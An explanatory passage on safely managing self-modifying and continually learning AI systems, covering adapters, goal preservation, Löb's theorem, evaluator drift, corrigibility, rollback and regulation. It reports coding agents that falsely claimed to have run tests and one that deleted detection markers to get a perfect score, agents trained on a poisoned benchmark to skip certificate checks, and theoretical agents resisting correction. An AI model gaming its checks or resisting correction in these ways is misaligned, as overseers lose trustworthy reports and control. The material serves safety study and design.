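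Wang and colleagues knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and could easily produce it. Without a known misbehaviour, there is nothing to measure in the third step. They also compared versions separated by only brief training, and expect that longer training may require other tools. Fine-tuning can suppress safety features, so checking only for increases would miss part of the change.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a test question before narrow fine-tuning could partly predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This could help engineers choose which questions to test. It is less clear that they can identify dangerous data this way. In Nadaf's experiment, the first training step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

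### Keeping the change in a removable adapter

An *adapter* stores an update separately from the original weights. In the common LoRA method, engineers freeze a table of weights W and train two much smaller tables, B and A. Leaving out a scaling factor, the model then calculates with

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32, the size that Domingues and colleagues used, has 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, as long as nobody has merged it into W or otherwise changed W.

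An adapter also gives a weight update something like an applicability condition. The delivery vehicle could load its shift-change adapter only during a shift change, so the update could not affect its behaviour at other times. This works only if the vehicle correctly recognises when a shift change is happening.

Adapters make a change reversible, but they don't show whether it is harmful. Even a small adapter can cause harm. Researchers have induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which would have only 8,192 numbers for the table above. Engineers also can't assume that if several adapters test as safe separately, one update trained on all the data would be just as safe. With the amount of bad data fixed, Nadaf found that training one model on four subjects together produced more misalignment than merging separately trained updates could explain.

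Removing an adapter also leaves behind whatever the model produced while using it, including training data for the next update. These data can be harmful even if they look innocent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Engineers who withdraw a harmful adapter should therefore discard the data it helped generate, even if they can find nothing wrong with them.

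## Keeping the goals and the checks fixed while the system changes itself

The checks above compare a changed system with a fixed standard. If the system can also edit its goals, its evaluator or the way it learns, the standard can change too. Suppose the delivery vehicle is allowed to edit the definition of "near" in its distance goal. If it shortens the distance from 1 m to 0.4 m, it can pass cart riders at full speed with half a metre of clearance, and a replay of its old cases will show fewer violations.

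| What the system changes | Example | Why an ordinary check may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Near" shrinks from 1 m to 0.4 m | Old violations no longer count |
| Evaluator | The scoring program stops counting blocked exits | The score rises although behaviour stays the same |
| Learning procedure | The vehicle stores a strategy after one success instead of ten | Behaviour changes only later, when worse strategies get in |

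### Which agents keep their goals

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because future versions of itself with the same goals are more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested this argument in a mathematical model and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

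At each step, an agent in the model chooses an ordinary action and also the goal it will have at the next step. A goal is a function u that gives each step a value between 0 and 1. Each later step counts less than the one before by a factor γ. The agents differ in how they value the future:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act according to | Value of a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present policy | u′ + γV(π) |
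| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | u + γV(π) |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | u + γV(π′) |

Here u′ and π′ are the goal and policy after the change, and V is the expected value of all later steps, calculated in the same way.

Suppose the delivery vehicle can either keep its goal, under which it earns an average of 0.8 per step for safe deliveries, or replace it with one that gives every step a value of 1, whatever happens. After the replacement, delivering anything would no longer increase its score, and it would earn only 0.1 per step by its original goal. With γ = 0.9, a constant value of c per step adds up to c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c.

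| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent counts the empty reward as success. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep delivering, so it sees no difference and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that the vehicle will sit idle and judges that outcome by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent values the future in this way. Such an agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, as long as it expects to do equally well by its original goal, so its designers do not have to penalise self-modification.

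The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent chooses optimally from the start.
- It knows how each self-modification will affect its behaviour.
- Its observations do not depend on its self-modifications.
- Nobody else changes its goal.
- The original goal describes what the designers want.

The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic agent playing chess for reward would not rewrite its goal, but it might rewrite the chess program to get the reward without winning.

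Real agents do not choose optimally. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails for agents of limited rationality. If an agent sometimes makes slightly suboptimal choices, its performance can deteriorate exponentially over successive self-modifications. Discounting is one reason. Everything the vehicle could earn from 42 steps onwards is worth only 8 × 0.9⁴² ≈ 0.096 today, so a vehicle that settled for any choice within 0.1 of the best could adopt a change that made it useless after 42 steps.

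### Rewriting only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that meets the realistic agent's standard by proof. Its initial software contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the software, the surroundings and the utility function. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates how the machine works:

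1. The solver works on its task while the searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof about it.
2. The proof must establish that switching to the rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
3. A checking instruction validates the proof and confirms that the time for the switch has not passed.
4. The machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher.

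The comparison in the second step makes each rewrite globally optimal in the sense that its proof already accounts for later rewrites. This is because the alternative to switching is to continue the search, which could produce a better rewrite later. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), a short history by Schmidhuber, adds that this holds even for a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher.

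The guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct. The machine might also never find a first proof, because nobody can derive from axioms how most changes to a complex system would affect expected utility.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

A system that demands proofs faces a further difficulty when it considers a successor that will prove things for itself. Suppose the vehicle takes an action only if its proof system T proves that the action is safe. It could switch to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. To approve the switch in advance, the vehicle might reason as follows:

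1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves about safety is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The first step follows from the successor's code, but T cannot supply the second. Write □P for "T proves P". The vehicle needs □P → P for every statement P that some action is safe. In 1955, Martin Löb proved that for any proof system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs,

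if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can prove P itself. The vehicle cannot even rule out that its successor will prove that driving off the loading platform is safe. That would require proving that T contains no contradiction, because a contradictory system can prove every statement.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

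1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom, and call the result T′. T′ then proves that T does not prove P.
3. Adding "P is false" creates a contradiction only if T proves P. T′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent.
5. Since the added axiom causes a contradiction, T proves P.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying agents in 2013 and examined partial solutions. In one, each successor uses a weaker proof system. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent with T₁₀ can approve a successor with T₉, but the tenth successor has only T₀ and cannot approve another in this way.

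Another approach replaces proof with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any chosen margin. Such work shows that a form of self-trust can be consistent, but it does not provide a practical agent. Too much trust is also dangerous. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that puts off a task forever because each version proves that a later one will do it.

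Engineers can avoid the obstacle by keeping a small proof checker fixed and having it check every proof the successor finds. The successor can then become better at finding proofs without the vehicle having to prove that T is sound. However, the engineers still have to assume that T is sound, and the system can never improve its own checker. Löb's theorem also does not affect ordinary verification, since proving that a particular plan keeps the vehicle on the platform does not require proving in T that T is sound.

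### Small changes tested by experience

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, proposed no longer requiring a system to prove that a change is beneficial before making it. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, gives three reasons for this proposal. Proofs depend on idealised assumptions about the world and about the constraints people want to impose. Löb's theorem causes self-modifying systems to lose trust in their successors. Finding a significant change that is provably beneficial takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search.

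In Steunebrink's alternative, experience-based AI, the system makes very small, additive, reversible changes without reasoning about them beforehand. Each change is tentative at first, gains influence as experience supports it, and disappears if experience contradicts it. The system grows from a small core of code written by its designers. Teachers test what it has understood to decide what it should learn next, and they can correct it early, while it is still weak and little is at stake.

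This method suits changes whose faults appear soon and do little damage. It works less well for safety goals. Experience would keep supporting waiting in the alcove until a fire broke out, and deleting the strategy afterwards would not undo the harm. The method also needs a stable standard for what counts as support, because a system that can edit the standard can justify any change.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

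The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, also tests changes instead of proving them useful, but it uses benchmarks. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks an agent, which studies its own failures and edits its own code, while the underlying language model stays fixed. The new version attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker versions can stay, because a later improvement may build on one of them.

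Over 80 rounds, the system's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. None of the changes the system made to itself came with a proof that it was useful, and for many of them such a proof would probably have been impossible.

In one experiment, some agents claimed to have run software tests when they had not, so the researchers added markers to the logs to detect false claims and scored the agents on the result. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. It still made false claims, but the detector could no longer find them.

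A later system, Hyperagents, lets a meta-agent edit both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for improving that agent. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) poisoned the system's benchmark with tasks involving self-signed certificates, which a program cannot verify in the normal way. The meta-agent added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Locking the evaluator would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the tests it contained.

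### A limit on how much the system can fit

Even a sound benchmark can mislead a learner that keeps expanding the range of patterns it can fit. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), first released as *Utility-Learning Tension*, examines this problem. The tension is that a change can raise the score an agent uses to judge its changes while weakening the conditions for reliable learning.

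For example, a learner might use the sign of a polynomial to divide points on a line into two classes, raising the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so it can label any d + 1 points in any way. With 20 data points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit even random labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly.

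The *VC dimension* of a family of models measures its capacity as the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learning from any data distribution if and only if the combined family of all models it could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a learner that could switch to any single-model family could reach every possible model, even though each of those families has a VC dimension of 0.

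Their *two-gate rule* accepts a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

- Validation: the measured error on separate data falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- Capacity: the new models belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that the statistics allow for any model in the family, and τ is the required improvement. The old and new measurements can each be wrong by at most ε, so if the measured error falls by 2ε + τ, the true error falls by at least τ. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by 5 points. If a learner's true error starts at 20% and the best possible is 5%, it can accept at most 15 changes.

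The learner can reuse the same validation data for all these changes because the bound covers the whole family at once. For K = 50 and 95% confidence, this requires about 130,000 examples, ignoring a constant factor in the formula.

The guarantee assumes that new data come from the same source as the old and, like the error budget for replay tests, limits only average error. It is also a worst-case bound, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than such bounds imply. Their proof that self-improvement can destroy learnability uses an agent that is directly rewarded for adding capacity. Ordinary agents may not behave this way, but the theory doesn't rule it out unless capacity is capped.

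The first version of the paper included small numerical experiments that compared unrestricted changes with the two-gate rule. The current version relies on proofs alone.

### Does this make behavioural checks insufficient?

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, argues that tests certify only how a system behaves now. A self-modifying system could pass them all while becoming harder to correct. Safety therefore also requires *teachability*, the ability to absorb corrections after any self-modification.

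The paper's own evidence is a small experiment with artificial data. One classifier stopped training at a set limit, and another continued to 2.4 times that limit. Both then received the same corrective training.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% ± 0.4 | 91.5% ± 0.5 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Improvement after correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

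The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment also tests the effect of longer training, since neither classifier modified itself. The paper presents it only as an illustration. Research on *loss of plasticity* gives better support, since it has found that deep networks can become worse at learning from new experience.

The capacity theorem limits a system's flexibility, so it also fits poorly with the 2026 argument, which is largely about too little flexibility. A system that had reduced itself to one unchangeable model would satisfy any cap on capacity, yet no correction could affect it.

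The narrower claim is sound because two systems that behave identically now can respond differently to a later correction, and a check that never applies a correction cannot detect the difference. But engineers can test for this difference through behaviour. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest giving a system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it changes, or checking whether it can unlearn something within a set number of examples. For the vehicle, engineers could teach a copy one new no-stopping zone after every major change, then test it at similar places it has not seen. They should also measure how many examples it needs. If the number rises from 10 to 200, the vehicle is becoming harder to correct, even if its deliveries are perfect.

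People can also correct a system without relying on its learning, such as by restoring an earlier version or adding a rule to its shield. The 2026 results therefore support adding tests of correctability to the existing checks, but they are not a reason to trust behavioural tests less in general.

### Protecting the standard

The two-gate rule works only if the agent cannot weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues note that if the agent can improve its guard, something must guard the guard, and so on without end. They leave this regress unsolved. In practice, engineers can end it by putting the final check where the agent has no permission to write. The agent proposes a change, and a separate system with its own credentials runs the tests, keeps the logs and installs the result. The agent that deleted the log markers could not have done so if another program had recorded its tool use.

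Evaluators still need updates, for example when the factory adds a new kind of exit. Engineers can then freeze the old and new versions of the agent and score both with both evaluators. Here is an invented result:

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70 | 78 |
| New agent | 69 | 77 |

The table shows that the agent got slightly worse and that the new evaluator gives scores eight points higher than the old one. Comparing only the old agent's score from the old evaluator with the new agent's score from the new evaluator would suggest an improvement from 70 to 77. Engineers should also read the cases on which the evaluators disagree, because equal averages can hide a safety violation that the new evaluator no longer counts.

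Changes to the learning procedure need a longer comparison because they alter later updates. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which engineers make two copies of the same system, let one learn with the old procedure and the other with the new one, and give both the same budget. A fixed external evaluator then compares the results.

Small revisions to an evaluator can add up, just as small losses in performance can. This is called *evaluator drift*. For example, ten revisions that each shorten the vehicle's 1 m limit by 3 cm reduce it to 70 cm. A protected reference set prevents this. It contains recorded cases for which people have set fixed verdicts, including clear violations such as the wait in front of the fire exit. Every new evaluator must reproduce those verdicts, even if it agrees closely with the previous one. Unlike the protected cases in replay tests, which check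 the agent's behaviour, the reference set checks the evaluator. The agent should not see the reference set, or it could learn to behave well only in those cases.

### When the fixed goal is wrong

Protecting a system's goals can also preserve mistakes in them, such as a goal the designers left out or worded badly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent resists correction. Suppose the designers want to add a rule that makes the vehicle slower. Judged by the agent's current goal, the change would reduce the vehicle's expected value from 8 to 7.5, so the agent would avoid the correction if it could do so and keep the expected value above 7.5. For the same reason, a realistic agent whose goal changes as it learns from people may modify itself to stop learning.

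Steunebrink's programme has a similar conflict. Its researchers want the system's values to become constraints that it protects against interference, but justified corrections are also interference, so the system could resist them.

One proposed solution is to make the agent indifferent to correction. Designers give the vehicle a bonus of 0.5 if they correct it, so that both outcomes are worth 8. The vehicle then gains nothing by resisting. But Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that it also has no reason to keep the correction mechanism working or to build it into its successors.

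Another solution is to give the agent a fixed goal of serving people's interests but leave it uncertain about what those interests are. Suppose the vehicle assigns a 70% chance that a new strategy is acceptable, which would be worth 1, and a 30% chance that it is harmful, which would be worth −4. Acting without checking has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. If the vehicle first checks with a supervisor who knows the answer, it acts only when the strategy is acceptable, which raises the expected value to 0.7 and makes the supervisor's corrections useful information. This works only while the vehicle remains uncertain and estimates that the supervisor's judgment is better than its own, so Wang and colleagues propose making the agent unable to remove its uncertainty about human goals.

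Neither solution is ready to replace outside control. For current systems, designers can keep the goals fixed against the system but open to authorised people. One possible division is this:

| Part | What the system may do | What people must do before a change |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Change them through the admission check | Review those that affect safety |
| Learning procedure | Propose a change | Compare paired continuations |
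| Evaluator | Propose a change | Run the old and new versions on the same frozen agents |
| Safety goals and reference set | Report a problem or suggest wording | Approve every changed verdict |
| Permissions | Nothing | Get agreement from a second person |

A corrected goal should change some verdicts in the reference set, and engineers can write down which ones they expect to change. If they reword the exit goal to let the vehicle halt there after a stop signal, only cases with such a signal should change from "broken" to "kept". Suppose 12 of 400 verdicts change, and 11 of those cases contain a stop signal. In the twelfth, the vehicle was waiting for a crowd to thin. The new wording is then too broad, and the engineers should narrow it before the vehicle uses it. A change in the system's vocabulary can also change verdicts and needs the same review.

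## Monitoring, undoing and documenting accepted changes

A learned change can be right when engineers accept it and wrong a week later. Suppose builders close the fire exit in the delivery vehicle's alcove and open a temporary one elsewhere. A supervisor tells the vehicle it may wait in the alcove until Friday, and the vehicle stores this as a note. The note breaks no safety goal while the exit is closed. On Saturday the exit reopens, and anything in the vehicle that still relies on the note becomes a hazard.

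Accepted changes can interact, so engineers retest them together. Even harmless experience can weaken an agent's safety as it accumulates, and a stored lesson may come to control more of the agent's behavior than anyone approved.

### How a note becomes a rule

Chen and colleagues describe this last problem as a series of transitions, each of the form

(s, ℓ, σ) → (s′, ℓ′, σ′).

Here, s is the form in which the system stores the information, such as a note or a skill. ℓ is the information's safety attributes, including its source, scope, authority and expiry date, and σ is the context of use. Each transition also has an operation and a condition that authorises it. The seven operations are adding, abstracting, activating, modifying, forgetting, propagating (copying to other places) and migrating (moving to a form with different powers). A transition is safe if the attributes needed for later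 uses remain valid, or if the system explicitly reduces what the information may be used for.

In one of their examples, an agent finishes a task and stores the feedback "verify account scope before using external tools". When stored as a reminder, this feedback may guide planning but cannot override what the user wants now. It would work like a rule if the agent instead stored it as an unconditional shortcut.

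Another note advises the agent to retry with a shorter plan. After repeated failures, the agent learns that it had lacked consent to use external accounts, so it rewrites the note as a rule to ask for confirmation whenever a task involves one. The new rule may well be an improvement, but the approval of the original note did not cover a rule for every task that involves an external account.

The vehicle's note could change in the same way within a few days:

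| Day | Form | Content | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Note | May wait in the east alcove until Friday, while its exit is closed | |
| Tuesday | Summary | May wait in the east alcove | The end date and the reason are gone |
| Wednesday | Skill | During a shift change, pull into the nearest alcove | It covers every alcove and directs movement |
| Thursday | Copy | A second vehicle receives the skill | The second vehicle has no record of the note |

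Permission to store information is therefore different from permission to act on it. Chen and colleagues suggest several levels of influence for stored items. The system might use an item only as background, as advice for a plan, or as authorisation for an action.

A permission can also lapse even if its stored text doesn't change. In a model by Zhang and Zhang that the survey describes, a permission remains valid only if any changes to the agent and its circumstances are ones the user allowed for, and it can never authorise more than a fixed limit. If the delivery vehicle gained a robotic arm, for example, its permission to "handle deliveries" might need renewal. The model's proof assumes that every action passes through a trustworthy monitor, and it does not show how often permissions lapse in practice.

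### From acceptance to recovery

Engineers can manage accepted changes in six steps:

1. Record where each change came from and what the system derived from it.
2. List the events that trigger a recheck.
3. Watch for violations and for gradual shifts in behaviour.
4. If something goes wrong, stop using the change and restore a validated state.
5. Find the change's descendants and recheck them.
6. Let learning resume, then test again.

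The contract record described earlier lists a strategy's evidence, version and dependencies. For recovery, it also needs the strategy's parents, the operation that produced it, the person or check that approved it, its highest permitted level of influence and its expiry date. The details depend on how the system stores the change. For a text memory, Pu and colleagues recommend recording whether the agent retrieved and used it. For an adapter, they recommend recording which model and other adapters were active alongside it. For merged weights, engineers need to know which updates went into the merge.

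A fixed schedule of rechecks could miss the exit's reopening by weeks, so engineers should also tie rechecks to events:

| Event | Example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency changes | The map shows a new exit | Every strategy that uses the map entry |
| A source expires or someone corrects it | The supervisor's permission ends | The note and its descendants |
| A lesson gains a wider role | A summary becomes a skill | Its scope and authority |
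| A goal, permission or evaluator changes | The exit goal gets new wording | Strategies that passed under the old version |
| Monitoring finds a problem | The shield intervenes more often | The strategies active at the time |

For gradual shifts, Chen and colleagues propose a measure called *boundary drift*. Engineers run the original and current systems on the same safety tests and calculate how much their decisions differ. If the vehicle decides differently in 9 of 200 tests, its drift could be reported as 4.5%. This figure doesn't show whether the changes are for better or worse, so engineers still have to read the nine cases. Seven might be slower passes near cart riders, and two might be stops in front of a fire exit.

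Blocking a bad action leaves its cause in place. A shield might keep the vehicle out of the alcove at every shift change, while the skill stays in the library and could still be used if the shield fails. Engineers should therefore count blocked actions and repaired strategies separately.

### Restoring a validated state

Engineers can restore an earlier version or remove only the faulty changes. Suppose the system has accepted 40 changes since its last validated version, and six of them came from the supervisor's note. Restoring that version would remove all 40. Removing only the six would keep more of what the system learned, but leave a combination of strategies that nobody has tested. If the danger is immediate, engineers can restore the old version first and then put the other 34 changes through the admission check again.

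The old version may also have faults. If it predates the cart-rider type, restoring it would make the vehicle pass riders too fast again. Engineers should test the old version against the current goals and surroundings before they rely on it. If it fails these tests, the vehicle needs a simpler fallback, such as staying parked in its depot.

### A withdrawn note that has already produced a skill

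On Saturday morning, the supervisor withdraws the note and the vehicle deletes it. At the next shift change, the vehicle still pulls into the alcove, because the skill no longer depends on the note.

The engineers first disable the skill without deleting it, since deletion could destroy the links they need for the search. They then follow the records forward from the note and find six descendants:

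| Descendant | Result of the recheck | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's summary | Repeats the expired permission | Delete |
| Alcove skill | Blocks the exit in 5 of 12 replayed shift changes | Withdraw, and propose a version limited to marked bays |
| Copy in the second vehicle | Has the same fault | Withdraw, and confirm that the vehicle no longer loads it |
| Eight-minute waiting limit | Works wherever the vehicle waits | Keep |
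| Three protected cases | Treat waiting in the alcove as correct | Add the condition that the exit is closed |
| Shift-change adapter | Trained on recordings of the waits | Unload, and retrain without them |

The protected cases are easy to overlook, but the replay test would reject the repair if they stayed unchanged. The waiting limit shows that something derived from a withdrawn lesson can still be sound.

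Experiments confirm that deleting the source is often not enough. In SkillJack, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, agents turned harmful records into skills. After the researchers deleted the records, 80.0% of attacks through those skills still succeeded. In another study, EVOMAL, coding agents wrote new skills by imitating eight harmful examples, which the researchers then removed. Five rounds later, an agent based on Qwen3 was still storing new skills with the harmful pattern in 68% of tasks, and one based on Gemma4 in 29.4%. Agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal immediately. The researchers planted the harmful material in both studies, so the results do not show how persistent an ordinary mistake would be.

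Lineage records can also be incomplete. The second vehicle might have described its waiting habit to a third one in a message that wasn't linked to the skill. To find these cases, engineers can simulate a shift change for each vehicle and see where it waits. Chen and colleagues add that a claim of recovery should cover only the descendants that engineers found and tested, and should name anything they could not reach. Here the engineers could report that they had dealt with all six known descendants but a third vehicle was offline and unchecked.

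Repair can also remove useful behaviour. On SkillMisevo-Bench, a test of skills that become unsafe, one method narrowed or retired faulty skills in two skill-learning agents. In later sessions, the rate of harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. Success while the agents were learning barely changed (58.4% before the repair method and 58.0% with it), so a check made only during learning would have missed most of the loss. Pu and colleagues therefore propose comparing clean-up that removes only the source with clean-up that also removes its descendants, and measuring both the remaining harm and the return of normal service.

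### Testing again after learning resumes

Passing a test right after a repair does not show that the repair will last. If the engineers forgot to remove 14 recordings in which waiting in the alcove had worked well, the vehicle could relearn the skill from them.

Chen and colleagues propose letting the system continue learning for a stated number of updates and then repeating the same safety tests. The engineers might run them after 10, 25 and 50 updates. If the vehicle returns to the alcove after 25, the repair may have missed something, the vehicle may have learned to return from new experience, or the evaluator may have changed. Lineage and version records help engineers distinguish these causes. Engineers can also record why they withdrew the skill, so that the admission check can reject similar ones on that basis.

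Further learning on good data may not remove a fault either. Pu and colleagues report that the Hyperagents instruction to skip certificate checks remained after learning on a clean benchmark. In the tested run, it disappeared when the benchmark explicitly penalised the vulnerability.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores software and data under the engineers' control. It cannot recall a message that someone has read, and reversing a payment may require the recipient to refund it. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei and colleagues point out that rolling back a robot's software cannot reverse wear or injury. In a hospital, rollback cannot recover a missed chance to treat a patient, and in a public office it does not by itself correct a wrongly denied benefit.

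These effects need their own remedies, such as refunds, corrected records and notices to the people affected. For public services and clinical care, Wei and colleagues recommend recording the rule version behind each decision, the evidence and the rule's admission history. A person who wants to appeal can then find out which rule was responsible, and the office can look for other decisions based on it.

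Rollback can even make an agent repeat an action. If an agent pays an invoice at noon and engineers then restore its memory from 11 o'clock, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the record of external actions outside the state they restore. AID-Guard, another system in the survey by Chen and colleagues, keeps such a record through crashes and retries. If it cannot determine whether a payment went through, it blocks a second attempt until it has confirmed that the first had no effect and can no longer go through. In ten crash-recovery tests with the payment service Stripe, the researchers observed no duplicate payments. In a separate test on harmless tasks, however, the strictest version lowered the success rate by 43.8 percentage points with a DeepSeek model and 35.4 with a Qwen model.

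Prevention matters more than recovery for irreversible actions. Wei and colleagues recommend authorisation checks and limits on spending or physical force, all outside the part of the system that can modify itself. Engineers can also delay outgoing messages for a few minutes to give a monitor time to stop them.

### What researchers have studied

The survey by Chen and colleagues draws on 683 papers, with a cutoff of 4 September 2026. It found much more work on how stored information enters a system and influences its behaviour than on repair. The survey also grades 12 groups of evaluations by whether they directly test each stage, test it partly or hardly test it at all:

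| Stage | Direct test | Partial test | Little or no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into the system | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Movement to another form or place | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Use in a later decision | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Visible unsafe behaviour | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Containment | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Rollback | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Verified deletion | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| A way for people to challenge stored information | 0 | 0 | 12 |

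Evidence is particularly sparse on repairing descendants and on testing again after learning resumes. The grades describe selected evaluations, so they do not estimate how common each kind of test is across the field. The sorting of the 683 papers is also tentative, because Chen and colleagues had low confidence in where they placed 549 of them and did not have two people classify the papers independently. Still, none of the 12 groups directly tested rollback or deletion, so the gap in repair research is clear.

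### How an outside assessor judges changes

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It gives an assessor who did not build the system a reason to believe that it is still safe after a change. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on expert workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress that such an argument is useful only in its intended context. They recommend that it adapt as the context changes, in a way that everyone concerned can follow. Ellis and colleagues treat monitoring systems in service as one source of evidence for the case.

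In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which engineers revise using operational data. For the delivery vehicle, the claim that it never blocks a fire exit might rest on the assumption that its map shows every exit in use. When the alcove's exit reopens, that assumption becomes false, and the claim is unsupported until someone corrects the map and rechecks the strategies that use it. An updated case gives the assessor better evidence, but the rules for the product determine whether a change needs fresh approval.

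| Rules | Change that needs no fresh approval | Change that needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | One that follows an authorised change plan | A significant change outside the plan, including a new intended use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose |
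| Aviation | A minor design change, which an approved design organisation may be able to approve itself | A major design change |
| UN rules on vehicle software updates | One that does not affect the vehicle's type approval | One that does |

The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority over *predetermined change control plans* in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. A plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can cover updates that the software installs automatically. For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a program that finds lung nodules so that it works with new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 92% of the nodules in a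 fixed test. A version that found only 90% would fall outside the plan, as would one that also diagnosed heart disease. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. To qualify, the provider must determine the changes to the system and its performance in advance and include them in the technical documentation. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which the providers of many high-risk systems carry out themselves, without an outside body. Under the original text, these duties begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so the duties may begin later than the 2024 text states.

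Aviation guidance is more restrictive about learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and excludes those that learn during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. An aircraft maker can still use flight data to train a better model, but must introduce it as a new version of the design.

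UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021 in countries that apply it, requires road vehicle manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects a type-approved system. If it does, they must extend the approval or obtain a new one. These rules suit updates that a manufacturer prepares and sends out better than strategies a car learns on its own. The United States has no type approval for cars, and manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for an assurance case and for indicators that show during operation whether the case's claims still hold.

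The factory vehicle's owners could agree a change plan with an assessor, similar to those for medical devices. The plan might let the vehicle adopt, without asking, any strategy it learns for waiting in a marked bay for up to eight minutes, as long as the strategy passes every protected case and breaks no safety goal. Waiting in an alcove, even one with no exit, would need fresh approval, as would any change to the eight-minute limit or the tests.
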